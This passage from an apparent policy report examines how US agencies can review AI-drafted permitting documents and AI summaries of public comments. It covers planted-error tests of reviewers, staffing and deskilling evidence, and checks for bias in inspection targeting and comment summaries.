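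Some of HUD's staff did exercise judgement, marking whether they agreed with each recommendation, disagreed, or wanted to delete more. One employee told the Post that in a couple of places the tool had wrongly concluded that a regulation went beyond the statute. To catch those errors, the employee had to know the law and have enough time to compare the regulation with the statute. DOGE has since disbanded, but its plan remains a useful warning because it gave people authority over every decision and almost no time to use it.

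The Department of Transportation's plan raised a similar problem. In December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 of its employees that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, ProPublica reported the following month. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said at a later meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he added, according to meeting notes. One employee understood that staff would be left to proofread the result.

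Proofreading a draft is a poor way to find what is missing from it. When the presenter had Gemini produce a proposed rule, the document appeared to lack the regulatory text, according to an employee who attended. The employee noticed because rule-writers know what a proposed rule contains. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that the agency must independently confirm that the reasoning is complete and reliable, which could take as much human effort as writing an ordinary rule. If he is right, most of the promised saving would disappear.

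The department's supporters have a serious argument about speed, because a complex rule can take years and a late safety rule can also lead to deaths. Since then, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), dated August, has required a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate any AI results used for a final action document. It also states that oversight should increase with the impact of the use. Whether the review amounts to more than proofreading will depend on how many hours managers allow for it.

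### Six ways to strengthen the review

An agency can change the order of the work, what it asks reviewers to write down, who else reads the draft, and how much power and time the reviewers have. It can also test them. Each of these costs something, and the costs add up quickly. Take the earlier example of a groundwater section, on which the tool saved 6 of 30 hours. With invented but realistic figures, the additions might look like this:

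| Arrangement | Extra hours per section | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist judges first, sees the AI's answer second | 1.5 | She may become attached to her first answer |
| Written reasons for accepting as well as rejecting | 1 | Reasons can turn into stock phrases |
| Planted errors in one section out of ten | 0.5 on average | A planted error could reach the public |
| Second reader for the conclusions | 3 | Takes another scarce specialist |
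| Protected time | None | Drafts wait in a queue |
| Authority to refuse | None, unless she uses it | Some refusals will be mistaken |

Together these use up all the time the tool saves. If the agency keeps the second reader only for the third of sections where an error would be most serious, that arrangement adds an average of 1 hour per section, and the tool still saves 2 hours per section.

The most direct protection against a persuasive AI draft is for the specialist to form her own judgement before reading it. The biologist first writes a few lines on whether the tortoise survey is adequate and how serious the loss of habitat would be, then compares her notes with the draft. If they disagree, she goes back to the evidence. If they agree, both may still rest on the same incomplete file. This arrangement also preserves some of the thinking that Dooling fears will disappear. It makes little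 sense for routine work, since a hydrologist who has already read all 5,000 letters doesn't need summaries of them.

The drawback is that people tend to welcome advice that confirms what they have just written. The agency can reduce this by having the tool list the strongest evidence against the specialist's view as well as its own conclusion. Ascher recommends asking for counterarguments, and running the same question more than once, because varying answers reveal uncertainty that a single confident answer would not show.

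Requiring written reasons for acceptance as well as rejection helps because most review forms make it easier to agree. A tired biologist who must explain a rejection but can accept with one click will accept. A useful reason names the evidence, such as "Two surveys, April and September, covered both washes; rainfall was near normal." A colleague learns nothing from "Reviewed and agreed." The agency should ask for reasons only on conclusions, because a specialist who has to justify every sentence about rainfall will soon paste the same words into each box or have a language model write them.

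A second reader can greatly reduce the errors that remain if she works independently. If the tool makes errors in 5% of statements and each reader catches 80%, the first leaves 1% and the second reduces that to 0.2%. In practice, both may overlook the same missing survey because neither knew it existed. If the second reader catches only half of what the first missed, 0.5% remains. She should therefore start from the sources and read the draft before seeing her colleague's notes. A reader from another office, or one who has worked on a neighbouring site, is more likely to know something the first reader doesn't.

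Protected time means that the agency schedules time for review before it generates drafts. If checking a groundwater section takes 14 hours and the hydrologist has 28 hours a week for it, the tool should send her two sections a week, even if it could write fifty overnight. If she had to review all fifty that week, she could spend only 34 minutes on each. Managers will find the limit frustrating because the software will appear idle.

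A specialist's authority to refuse an AI draft matters most when correcting it would take longer than starting again. She should be able to send the draft back, or write the section herself, without asking permission. If a manager overrules her, the manager should write down why and sign for the conclusion. Some specialists will refuse good drafts because they dislike the tool, so the agency should look into repeated refusals, starting by asking what was wrong with the drafts.

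### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The formula uses the share of errors that reviewers catch. Counting corrections is not enough to calculate this share, because the number of errors reviewers miss is unknown. A colleague can measure it by planting mistakes of known kinds in a copy of a draft and counting how many the reviewer finds.

The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones. For the solar farm, the colleague might change a well depth, remove "not" from a sentence about burrows, replace the current tortoise survey with an old one, and delete the rancher's point from the comment summary. If every planted error is a wrong number, the exercise won't measure how well reviewers notice omissions.

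If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 80%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. If 5% of the tool's statements are wrong, roughly 0.6% to 1.7% of all statements would still be wrong after the review. Pooling results across several reviewers narrows the range and avoids judging one person on a handful of cases.

The same exercise gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose the reviewer also finds 16 errors that nobody planted. If she catches 80% of real errors too, the draft contained about 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 of them, so about 4 remain. This works only if the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. They are often harder, since the colleague can plant only mistakes she can think of.

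The agency should tell staff that it plants errors, but not where. They will resent a secret test. A reviewer who fears punishment may reject correct statements to be safe, so the agency should first use the results to change the process, by allowing more time, shortening sessions or assigning a different reviewer to that subject. The colleague who plants the errors must also keep a list of them all, and the tool should block anyone from exporting the test copy as a final document.

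These tests can show whether reviewers trust the tool too much or too little. The agency can ask each reviewer to guess how many errors the tool makes per 100 statements, then compare the guess with the measured rate. If the measured rate is 5, a reviewer who guesses 1 probably reads too quickly, while one who guesses 20 is likely to waste time rechecking sound paragraphs. Showing both of them which kinds of section the tool gets wrong is more helpful than telling them it is "95% accurate".

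### Warning signs

Many agencies will be tempted to track the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, because software can count it automatically. A low rate looks like proof of a good tool, but it can equally come from a poor tool and a reviewer who has stopped looking:

| In 1,000 statements | Good tool, careful reviewer | Poor tool, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
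| Errors in the draft | 20 | 95 |
| Share caught | 95% | 20% |
| Overrides | 19 (1.9%) | 19 (1.9%) |
| Errors left | 1 | 76 |

A high override rate is just as hard to interpret, because the reviewer may be replacing correct statements with incorrect ones. The override rate is useful only alongside the share of planted errors the reviewer catches and a second specialist's check of a random sample of accepted statements. The agency also has to save the AI's original text to compare it with the reviewer's version, but the Transportation Department's policy, for example, calls for deleting AI prompts and outputs after seven days unless staff transfer them to the official records.

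Several other signs are cheap to watch for:

- Reviewers accept sections in less time than it takes to read them.
- They rarely open the source passages behind important conclusions.
- Their written reasons repeat the same phrases from one project to the next.
- They check drafts that favour refusal much more closely than drafts that favour approval, or the reverse, which may indicate selective adherence.
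- The catch rate falls after a new model arrives or as a deadline approaches.
- Nobody has refused a draft for months, and specialists say privately that they wouldn't dare.

These signs are reasons to plant more errors or recheck a sample, but none of them proves that a review has failed. A reviewer may know a source too well to need to open it, and short reviews are normal for short sections.

The agency should decide in advance what result would make it stop using its current review process. If it can tolerate errors in 1% of statements and the tool gets 5% wrong, reviewers must catch at least 80% of the errors. If the measured catch rate drops to 60%, 2% of statements in the final document will be wrong, twice what the agency agreed to accept. It should then send fewer drafts to each reviewer, add a second reader, or go back to writing those sections by hand until the rate recovers.

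## Keeping enough specialists and keeping their skills

An agency can go back to writing sections by hand only if it still employs people who know how. It needs the same people for review. To notice that a groundwater section leaves out nearby wells, a hydrologist has to know what the section should contain, and she probably learned that by writing such sections herself.

An agency can lose this ability without anyone deciding to give it up. When a hydrologist retires, her manager may leave the post empty because the tool drafts so quickly. A junior biologist who always starts from an AI draft never has to work out which surveys to look for, so he may never learn how. Some researchers call this "never-skilling". Deskilling, by contrast, is the loss of an existing skill through lack of practice, and it could happen even to a biologist with twenty years' experience if she only approves conclusions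 she used to reach herself.

Even diligent specialists can lose their skills this way. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out that accepting advice that is usually right makes sense each time, but it removes the practice that makes people experts. A more accurate tool could make the problem worse, because staff would have even less reason to do the work themselves.

### Skill loss among colonoscopists

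The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The study looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the counts as 226 of 795 and 145 of 648. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

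Other explanations are possible. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the patients seen before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Among experienced doctors, the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting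 for differences between patients, there was no significant change in either group between the periods before and after AI. Some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. A permit office would be more like the Polish centres, because its staff would use the tool most weeks and occasionally have to work without it.

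The six-point fall is still a poor guide to what would happen in that office. A colonoscopist repeatedly looks for the same kinds of growth, and a laboratory can confirm what she removes. A BLM biologist may judge the adequacy of tortoise surveys only a few times a year and never learn whether she was right. She must also weigh evidence and give reasons, which the colonoscopy studies did not test. She could lose less skill than the doctors did, but she could also lose more, because a drafting tool takes over much more of the work than software that draws a box around a polyp.

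### Patent lawyers and students

Patent applications are closer to permit documents, since both are technical texts with legal consequences. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms, some of whom received an AI drafting tool for three months. Independent lawyers scored the work without knowing who had used AI. Drafts written with the tool scored 0.34 standard deviations higher after 10 days and 0.38 higher after 90.

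The lawyers then reviewed a patent application without AI. Among those with at least seven years' experience, lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not, which is evidence against the idea that AI always erodes expertise. Junior lawyers who had used it showed no average gain, but more of them scored high and more scored low. Yet the tool had improved juniors' drafts more than seniors', so a manager looking only at the drafts would have thought the juniors were learning the most. Autor told Fortune that "young professionals need to beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*).

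The finding about juniors rests on only 24 people who did the unaided review, seven of whom had worked without the tool. It shows a lack of improvement, not a decline. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that Google funded the trial and already worked with the firms, and that three months cannot show what happens over a career.

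Differences in how people use AI may explain part of the spread. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically. Novices more often copied and pasted its work, or checked it only superficially. Ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to get less of the task done, so staff under a deadline would be tempted to drop them.

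Experiments with students also suggest that AI can help people learn. In one by the economist Reyes and colleagues, students who used AI to explain concepts wrote better essays a week later without it, while students who had it generate text lost their gains once access ended. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a trial in which law students who used AI early in a task did better later, even without it. Junior reviewers could therefore use AI to find sources or explain an aquifer test, as long as they do not start from a finished AI draft.

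### Fewer people and tighter deadlines

US agencies are adopting these tools while short of staff. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need a U.S. Permitting Corps*, published in July 2026, federal permitting roles have fallen by 20% to 30% since the beginning of 2025. The losses include environmental scientists, data analysts, project managers and people who interpret regulations.

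The remaining staff work under several deadlines:

| Review | Time allowed | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessment | 1 year | 2023 law |
| Environmental impact statement | 2 years | 2023 law |
| Assessment under Interior's emergency procedures | 14 days | April 2025 policy |
| Impact statement under Interior's emergency procedures | 28 days | April 2025 policy |
| NRC decision on a new reactor | 18 months | May 2025 executive order |

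Interior's emergency procedures apply to projects for oil, gas, coal, uranium and critical minerals, so the solar farm would not qualify. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *NEPA — Department of the Interior*, the department announced that it would assess the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah in 14 days, a process that typically takes a year. States have sued, arguing that no qualifying emergency exists. A biologist who gets a 14-day review in January cannot survey for tortoises in April and still meet the deadline, however fast an AI tool writes.

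Congress has now added more deadlines. On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls the biggest overhaul of the federal permitting process in decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) reports that the act puts nearly every stage of a NEPA review on a timetable. If a review is overdue for long enough, the head of a key permitting agency is barred from travelling more than 25 miles from headquarters. The law excuses delays caused by natural disasters, national emergencies and government shutdowns of more than two weeks, but not those caused by a lack of staff or money.

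The Federation of American Scientists' *BAAJA Assumes a Government We Haven’t Built Yet (But Should)* (2026) objects that the act tracks how fast agencies decide but does little to check whether they decide well. It also quotes Alex Mechanick's more favourable view that the act is "first and foremost a state capacity bill". The act creates new categorical exclusions, which could leave specialists more time for projects that still need a full study.

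### Can AI make up for missing staff?

Swedish breast screening offers the best evidence that a smaller staff can keep up with its caseload. Sánchez reports that in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support cut the work of reading scans by 44%, while cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening the agency's reviews, by months according to the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*.

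The opposing view is that AI hides a shortage of specialists. If drafts keep arriving on time, people outside the office may not notice that one hydrologist now checks what three used to write. The Swedish researchers could check for missed cancers by counting those that appeared between screenings, and they found no more with AI than without. A permitting agency has no similar count of overlooked wells. Faster reviews could mean that AI is doing the missing specialists' work, or that nobody is. An agency that has not measured how many errors its reviewers catch should assume that it is still short of staff.

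The Federation of American Scientists proposes a US Permitting Corps of professionals from different fields who would work alongside agency teams, possibly under the federal Permitting Council. It also recommends targeted hiring of scientists, project managers and regulatory specialists, better training in digital tools and shared data, and rewards tied to project outcomes. A corps could supply a second hydrologist for a few months, although that person would not know the area as well as someone who has worked there for years. The rewards should depend on the errors reviewers catch and whether decisions survive a challenge, as well as on speed.

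### How faster drafting moves the bottleneck

Corvinak's *the first draft problem where ai productivity is already real* (2026) gives an optimistic example in which a lawyer's drafting time falls from four hours to forty minutes while revision still takes two hours, so the lawyer finishes in less than half the time. In an agency, different people often draft and check, so the gain depends on whoever has the least time to spare. *AI as Normal Technology* similarly argues that the speed of human decision-makers limits how far AI can accelerate legal work.

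Suppose four junior staff have 120 hours a week between them, and one senior hydrologist has 28 hours for checking. By hand, a groundwater section takes 20 hours to draft and 4 to check. With AI, juniors spend 3 hours preparing each draft. Checking might now take 7 hours, because nobody has read the sources closely before the hydrologist sees the text. The figures are invented:

| Arrangement | Juniors can supply | Hydrologist can check | Finished per week |
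|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting by hand, 4 hours' checking | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| AI drafts, 4 hours' checking | 40 | 7 | 7 |
| AI drafts, 7 hours' checking | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| AI drafts; juniors check sources for 5 hours, hydrologist checks conclusions for 2 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| The same, but with two sections a week drafted by hand | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Drafting becomes more than six times as fast, but the office finishes only one more section a week, or two fewer if checking takes longer. In the third arrangement, a manager could cut three of the four junior posts and still get four sections a week. But the one remaining junior could not prepare and check four sections a week, so the office could no longer switch to the fourth arrangement. It would also have only one person in training to replace the hydrologist.

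The last arrangement doubles the original output and still gives juniors some practice at drafting. They spend 80 hours on ten AI-drafted sections and 40 hours writing two themselves. The hydrologist spends 20 hours on the AI-drafted sections and 8 on the other two. The office finishes two fewer sections a week than it would if AI drafted them all.

### Protecting practice and setting a minimum staff

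*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a trade-off in which keeping a less skilled worker involved lowers output now but builds skill for later. The paper also considers workers who can leave, which is a serious problem for an agency if the biologists it trains move to consultancies. Some managers will therefore see practice as a poor investment, so the agency should set aside time for it centrally.

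Specialists should regularly complete a review without the tool. One section in ten might be enough at first, though no study has established the right share. The agency should plant errors in the material for some of these reviews and compare the share specialists catch with the share they catch in AI-assisted work. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which concerns medical training, considers deskilling relatively easy to detect because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. To make that comparison, an agency needs assessment results for its specialists from before it introduced the tool.

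Juniors should write their own draft before they see the AI version, then explain the differences to a senior colleague. Otherwise the AI's answer may stop them from admitting that they don't know. *The Capability Transfer* describes an experiment in which the share of people withholding judgement fell from 35% without AI to 1% when AI advice appeared automatically. The experiment deliberately used advice that was nearly always wrong, so the effect of mostly correct advice is unknown. Nobody has tested this way of training permit reviewers. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

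The agency also needs a minimum number of qualified reviewers in each discipline, based on the time checking takes:

reviewers needed = sections per week × checking hours per section ÷ weekly review hours per person

Six groundwater sections at 7 hours each take 42 hours. At 28 hours per reviewer, that work requires 1.5 reviewers, so the office needs two hydrologists. A manager who used the 3 hours of drafting time instead would conclude that one was more than enough. The agency should add a third if it wants second readings or cover for illness. If the office has fewer than two, it should borrow a reviewer or send fewer drafts for checking, and report the shortage to whoever sets its budget. The new law does not excuse delays caused by understaffing, so the agency has to raise the problem before it misses a deadline.

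Finally, managers should decide in advance how to use any saved time, or they may lose it in the next budget. In the earlier example, the tool still saved 2 hours per groundwater section after the agency strengthened its review, or 40 hours over twenty sections. A hydrologist could use that time to visit the rancher in August, measure the well and talk to the neighbours, who may know of other wells that are not in any document the tool can search.

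## Checking for bias and making sure public comments are heard

Bias is a pattern of error that repeatedly favours some people or some conclusions. It can enter a review through old documents, the applicant's own studies, summaries of public comments, and the choice of sites to inspect. For example, neighbours' wells may be missing from an agency's files because nobody ever asked about them. An AI tool that works from those files will keep leaving the wells out of its drafts, and the same kind of people will lose out each time.

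### Old reviews and applicants' studies

The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, a conservation group that reported on a PNNL webinar, says PermitAI does not track whether a court found a past NEPA document inadequate or whether the document's information is out of date. The group says old reviews may deal poorly with Tribal consultation and subsistence (hunting, fishing and gathering for food). It fears that AI will "reproduce old mistakes at a faster pace".

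Suppose none of twelve earlier solar reviews mentions a plant that a local Tribe gathers. A list of required topics built from those reviews won't include the plant, so software that uses the list to mark gaps won't flag its absence. PNNL could fix part of this by using the court decisions in PermitLex to attach a warning to any review that a judge rejected. But most reviews never reach a court, so specialists and people who know the area also have to look for what the whole collection leaves out.

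An applicant's study can narrow the question even if every statement in it is true. Suppose the developer's consultants studied only wells within one mile of the solar farm, and the rancher's well is a mile and a half away. When the hydrologist asks the tool about nearby wells, it accurately quotes the sentence "The project will not affect any well in the study area." She is more likely to notice that the study left out the rancher's well if she writes down her own questions, including how far the effect could reach, before she opens the developer's file. If the tool also shows who paid for each study, she can see when all the evidence for a conclusion comes from the applicant.

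### Sending inspectors back to the same places

Inspectors can visit only a small share of the sites they regulate, so some agencies use models to predict where they will find violations. Suppose 20% of plants in both the north and the south of a state break the rules, but inspectors made 90 visits in the north and 10 in the south, finding 18 violators in the north and 2 in the south. A model that allocates visits in proportion to the number of violations found will again assign 90% of them to the north, and next year's data will seem to confirm the choice. A model that compares violation rates will treat the two areas alike, although its estimate for the south is based on only ten visits.

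EPA's only deployed high-impact AI use is a hazardous-waste tool trained on historical compliance data. It appears to be the model that the University of Chicago's E&E Lab developed with EPA from 15 years of records. The model predicts where an inspection would uncover a severe violation, which is closer to comparing rates than to counting past cases. Data Science for Social Good, a fellowship programme, worked on an early version. EPA experts told the team that facilities that had under-reported their waste might be more likely to break the rules later, and the team added this to the model.

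The developers knew that past inspections might not be a reliable guide. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* reports that the data covered only about 2% of sites. On those data, the model seemed likely to raise the share of inspections that find a severe violation by 46%. To check whether this held more widely, the researchers compared the model's choices with EPA's own in a national field test, and the increase was 79%.

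This is good evidence that the model finds more violators than EPA's earlier method. But the measure counts only the sites that inspectors visit, so it doesn't show what is happening at sites that neither the model nor EPA selected. It could rise even if the model left out one town altogether.

An agency that uses a model to target inspections can check it for bias by choosing some sites at random. Suppose the agency makes 1,000 visits a year, and finds violations on 50% of targeted visits but would find them on only 20% of random ones. If it made 100 of the visits random, it would find violations on about 30 fewer visits. But it could then estimate the violation rate across all sites to within about 8 percentage points, and may discover a kind of violator that the model never picks.

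Random inspections become more important as routine ones disappear. England's Environment Agency is moving from fixed-interval to risk-based inspections, according to Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (2026). One of its applications looks for anomalies in the waste returns that operators file, which could draw attention to a site that inspectors have rarely visited. But fixed-interval inspections produced data that didn't depend on anyone's prediction.

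The designers' other choices also affect who gets inspected. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021), in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, built trial models for enforcing water pollution law and showed that such choices could create or reduce unequal effects. These choices can also influence later permits, because a factory that nobody has inspected has no recorded violations, and its owner can cite that clean record in the next application.

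### Unequal summaries

Summaries can treat people unequally even when everything in them is true. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), which is about debates in the European Parliament, distinguishes between leaving some groups out and misrepresenting what they said. Reviewers are less likely to notice omissions.

A study from the London School of Economics found mostly omissions and softened language. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London and made a second version of each with the gender swapped. Four models summarised both versions. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences, but Google's Gemma described the same needs less directly when the person was a woman:

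| Word in Gemma's summaries | Uses for women | Uses for men |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 1 | 18 |
| Unable | 276 | 373 |
| Complex | 105 | 167 |
| Despite | 753 | 478 |

In one pair, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Across all four models, Rickman found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million opportunities, so a check for fabrication would have found almost nothing wrong. Llama 3 and Gemma were small models released in 2024, the other two dated from 2019, and the records were short. The results still show that two models of similar size and age can differ greatly, so an agency can't assume its model is fair because another one is.

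The test closest to permitting comes from Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*. They took 182 real public comments, 102 about the Interior Department's NEPA rules and 80 about an EPA proposal. They removed any signs of who had written them, then added one of 16 names and one of two occupations, financial analyst or street vendor. Eight models produced more than 106,000 summaries of the comments.

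Only occupation had a consistent effect. Summaries of comments attributed to a street vendor were about 1% less similar in meaning to the original and used language 0.7 school grades simpler. Gender had no effect, and the effects of race were inconsistent and seemed to depend on particular names. Adding spelling and grammar mistakes changed almost nothing. In an exploratory analysis, the gap between the occupations was wider for poorly argued comments.

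The score measures overlap in subject matter, so an average difference of 1% could reflect slightly different wording in every summary, which may be trivial, or an argument missing from a few of them. The size of the difference also varied between suppliers. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, checks security and reliability but not fairness, so an agency could choose a less fair model without knowing it.

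People also reveal who they are through how they write. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in users' writing consistently influenced models' answers about subjects such as law, medicine and government benefits. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) found race and gender bias in summaries of people's life stories. Neither study used public comments, but both are reasons to vary the writing style as well as the name when testing for bias.

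### High scores that miss arguments

The UK government's Incubator for AI has published an unusually detailed evaluation of its comment tool, Consult. The tool proposes a list of themes for each question, officials revise the list, and the tool then assigns themes to every response. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as injections. Six reviewers checked the assigned themes and left them unchanged for 60% of responses. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76 out of 1:

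F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In an earlier evaluation, agreement between two human reviewers scored 0.81, so Consult agreed with reviewers almost as closely as people did with each other. However, the Scottish reviewers saw the tool's answer before giving their own and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response, so some of their agreement with it may reflect automation bias.

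The tool did much worse with responses that didn't fit the list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. About a third of the time that reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so the tool had recorded no reason where a reviewer thought there was one. The tool wasn't the only cause of these differences. Reviewers sometimes used "Other" by mistake, and they later felt that the tool's original list had covered most of the missing themes before people shortened it.

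Makinson and colleagues considered the differences minor because they hardly changed the ranking of themes. A ranking is a reasonable measure if officials mainly want to know which concerns are most common. In a NEPA review, the rancher's well would rank at the bottom but could still change the groundwater analysis. The evaluation also gives no results by group, so readers can't tell whether the tool served some respondents worse than others.

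Labelling a comment as support or opposition tells an agency even less about its arguments. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models were 93% to 96% accurate at identifying whether the writer supported the rule. When they chose their own themes, all four agreed on only 1.4% of comments, and 78.3% of comments received three or four different themes. Some of those themes may differ only in wording.

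The researchers then gave the models a list of 17 categories written by experts. Full agreement rose to 29.9%, but accuracy on themes ranged from 41% to 70%. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hid disagreements about what a comment meant without resolving them. This matters for the Transportation Department, which, according to SEJ, uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. A high accuracy score for sentiment would be very weak evidence that the department had understood people's reasons.

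### Lone letters and mass campaigns

Public comments differ from survey responses because a single comment may contain the only decisive fact. If 4,999 people say whether they like a proposed solar farm and one person sends ten years of well measurements, the hydrologist reviewing it needs to see those measurements. A tool that summarises the most common concerns would leave them out.

Some knowledge also fits no single category. A Tribal elder might explain that families gather a plant in a certain wash after the first autumn rain, and that animals move through at the same time. This concerns vegetation, wildlife, water and cultural resources. If the tool divides the passage among those four categories, each specialist gets a fragment, and nobody learns why the timing of construction matters. Tribes are also governments that BLM consults directly, so the agency shouldn't use comment software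 to replace that consultation.

Mass campaigns make individual letters harder to find. Kim and colleagues removed 6,923 of the 9,438 comments they collected, or nearly three-quarters, as near-duplicates. An agency also needs to remove duplicates, but if a rancher signs a 600-word campaign letter and adds "my well drops every August", software may treat it as one more copy. The software should therefore compare each copy with the standard text and show staff whatever the sender added.

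Campaigns can now use AI to word every letter differently, which makes duplicates harder to detect. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo from the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that Southern California's air pollution authority received more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against a proposal to phase out gas appliances, and then rejected the proposal. This doesn't prove that the comments decided the vote.

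An agency can limit the effect of a mass letter campaign by grouping letters by argument instead of wording. A campaign of 20,000 letters then appears as one argument, and a single letter from a rancher about a well appears as another. Staff should assess both arguments on their evidence.

An agency shouldn't discard a letter merely because AI helped to write it. Measurements from a well, for example, are equally useful whoever typed the letter. In an experiment, Arsenault and Kreps (2026, *Whose Voice Counts?*) found that language models made comments significantly easier to write, which could help people who have useful knowledge but struggle with official language. Letters sent in the names of people who never agreed to them are a different problem, which the agency can investigate by contacting a sample of the supposed senders.

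### The agencies' case and the criticism

Agencies have good reasons to want help sorting public comments. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. In the slides for *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Approaches to Improve Permitting Outcomes and Efficiency*, Munikoti of PNNL describes sorting comments by hand as tedious and demanding, and proposes that AI sort them first and specialists then correct the results.

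Software may also reduce some human bias. Reviewers of Consult liked that its themes came from the responses rather than from what officials expected to hear. Human sorting is itself an imperfect standard, since two people in the earlier evaluation chose exactly the same themes only 62% of the time. The UK's science and technology department, DSIT, has promised that officials will always review the themes and how the tool sorts responses into them. It planned more testing before deciding on wider use.

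Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in agency rulemaking. Since agencies are using it anyway, Skerry proposes safeguards that include disclosure, human verification, public reports comparing AI with human alternatives, and a way for people to complain. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center accepts that better searching could be useful but objects that comments are "not just data points to be processed". The critics are right that sorting comments quickly can lead an agency to dismiss them without enough thought. But an overworked employee with 5,000 letters may also miss the rancher's well, so the agency should run the same checks on its manual process.

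### Testing with paired comments

The first check is to give the tool two versions of a comment that differ only in who seems to have written them. Staff take real letters, remove identifying details and add different names or occupations. In other versions, they change the style or language but keep every fact. People have to check the versions by hand. Kim and colleagues planned to check only a sample of their automatically edited comments, but the software made so many mistakes that they reviewed all of them.

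Staff also need to test whatever they use to score the summaries. Rickman rejected one program for measuring sentiment because it gave different scores to the original records when only the gender had changed. For permitting, a simpler measure is whether the important point survived. Suppose 200 letters each contain one technical point, and the tool summarises a version from an analyst and a version from a street vendor:

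| | Vendor's summary keeps the point | Vendor's summary loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's summary keeps the point | 180 | 14 |
| Analyst's summary loses it | 4 | 2 |

The tool keeps the point in 97% of summaries of the analyst's comments and 92% of summaries of the vendor's. Of the 18 pairs where the results differ, the tool omits the vendor's point in 14 and the analyst's in 4. If occupation made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time, so the agency should investigate.

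Staff should run some pairs more than once. When the tool summarises many letters together, they should also shuffle the letters. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* warns that such summaries can depend on the order of the input and under-represent minority views.

### Calculating recall for each group

Paired comments can show whether the tool reacts to the writer's apparent identity, but not whether it misses concerns that come mostly from one group. To check for that, the agency can reuse the points that specialists identified in real letters when they tested the tool, and calculate recall separately for each group of commenters. CommentNEPA's published recall figures don't include this breakdown.

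Suppose specialists find 1,000 points in letters about the solar farm:

| Who wrote the letter | Points found by specialists | Points found by the tool | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, agencies and organisations | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Residents writing in English | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| Residents writing in Spanish | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Tribal governments and members | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 920 | 92% |

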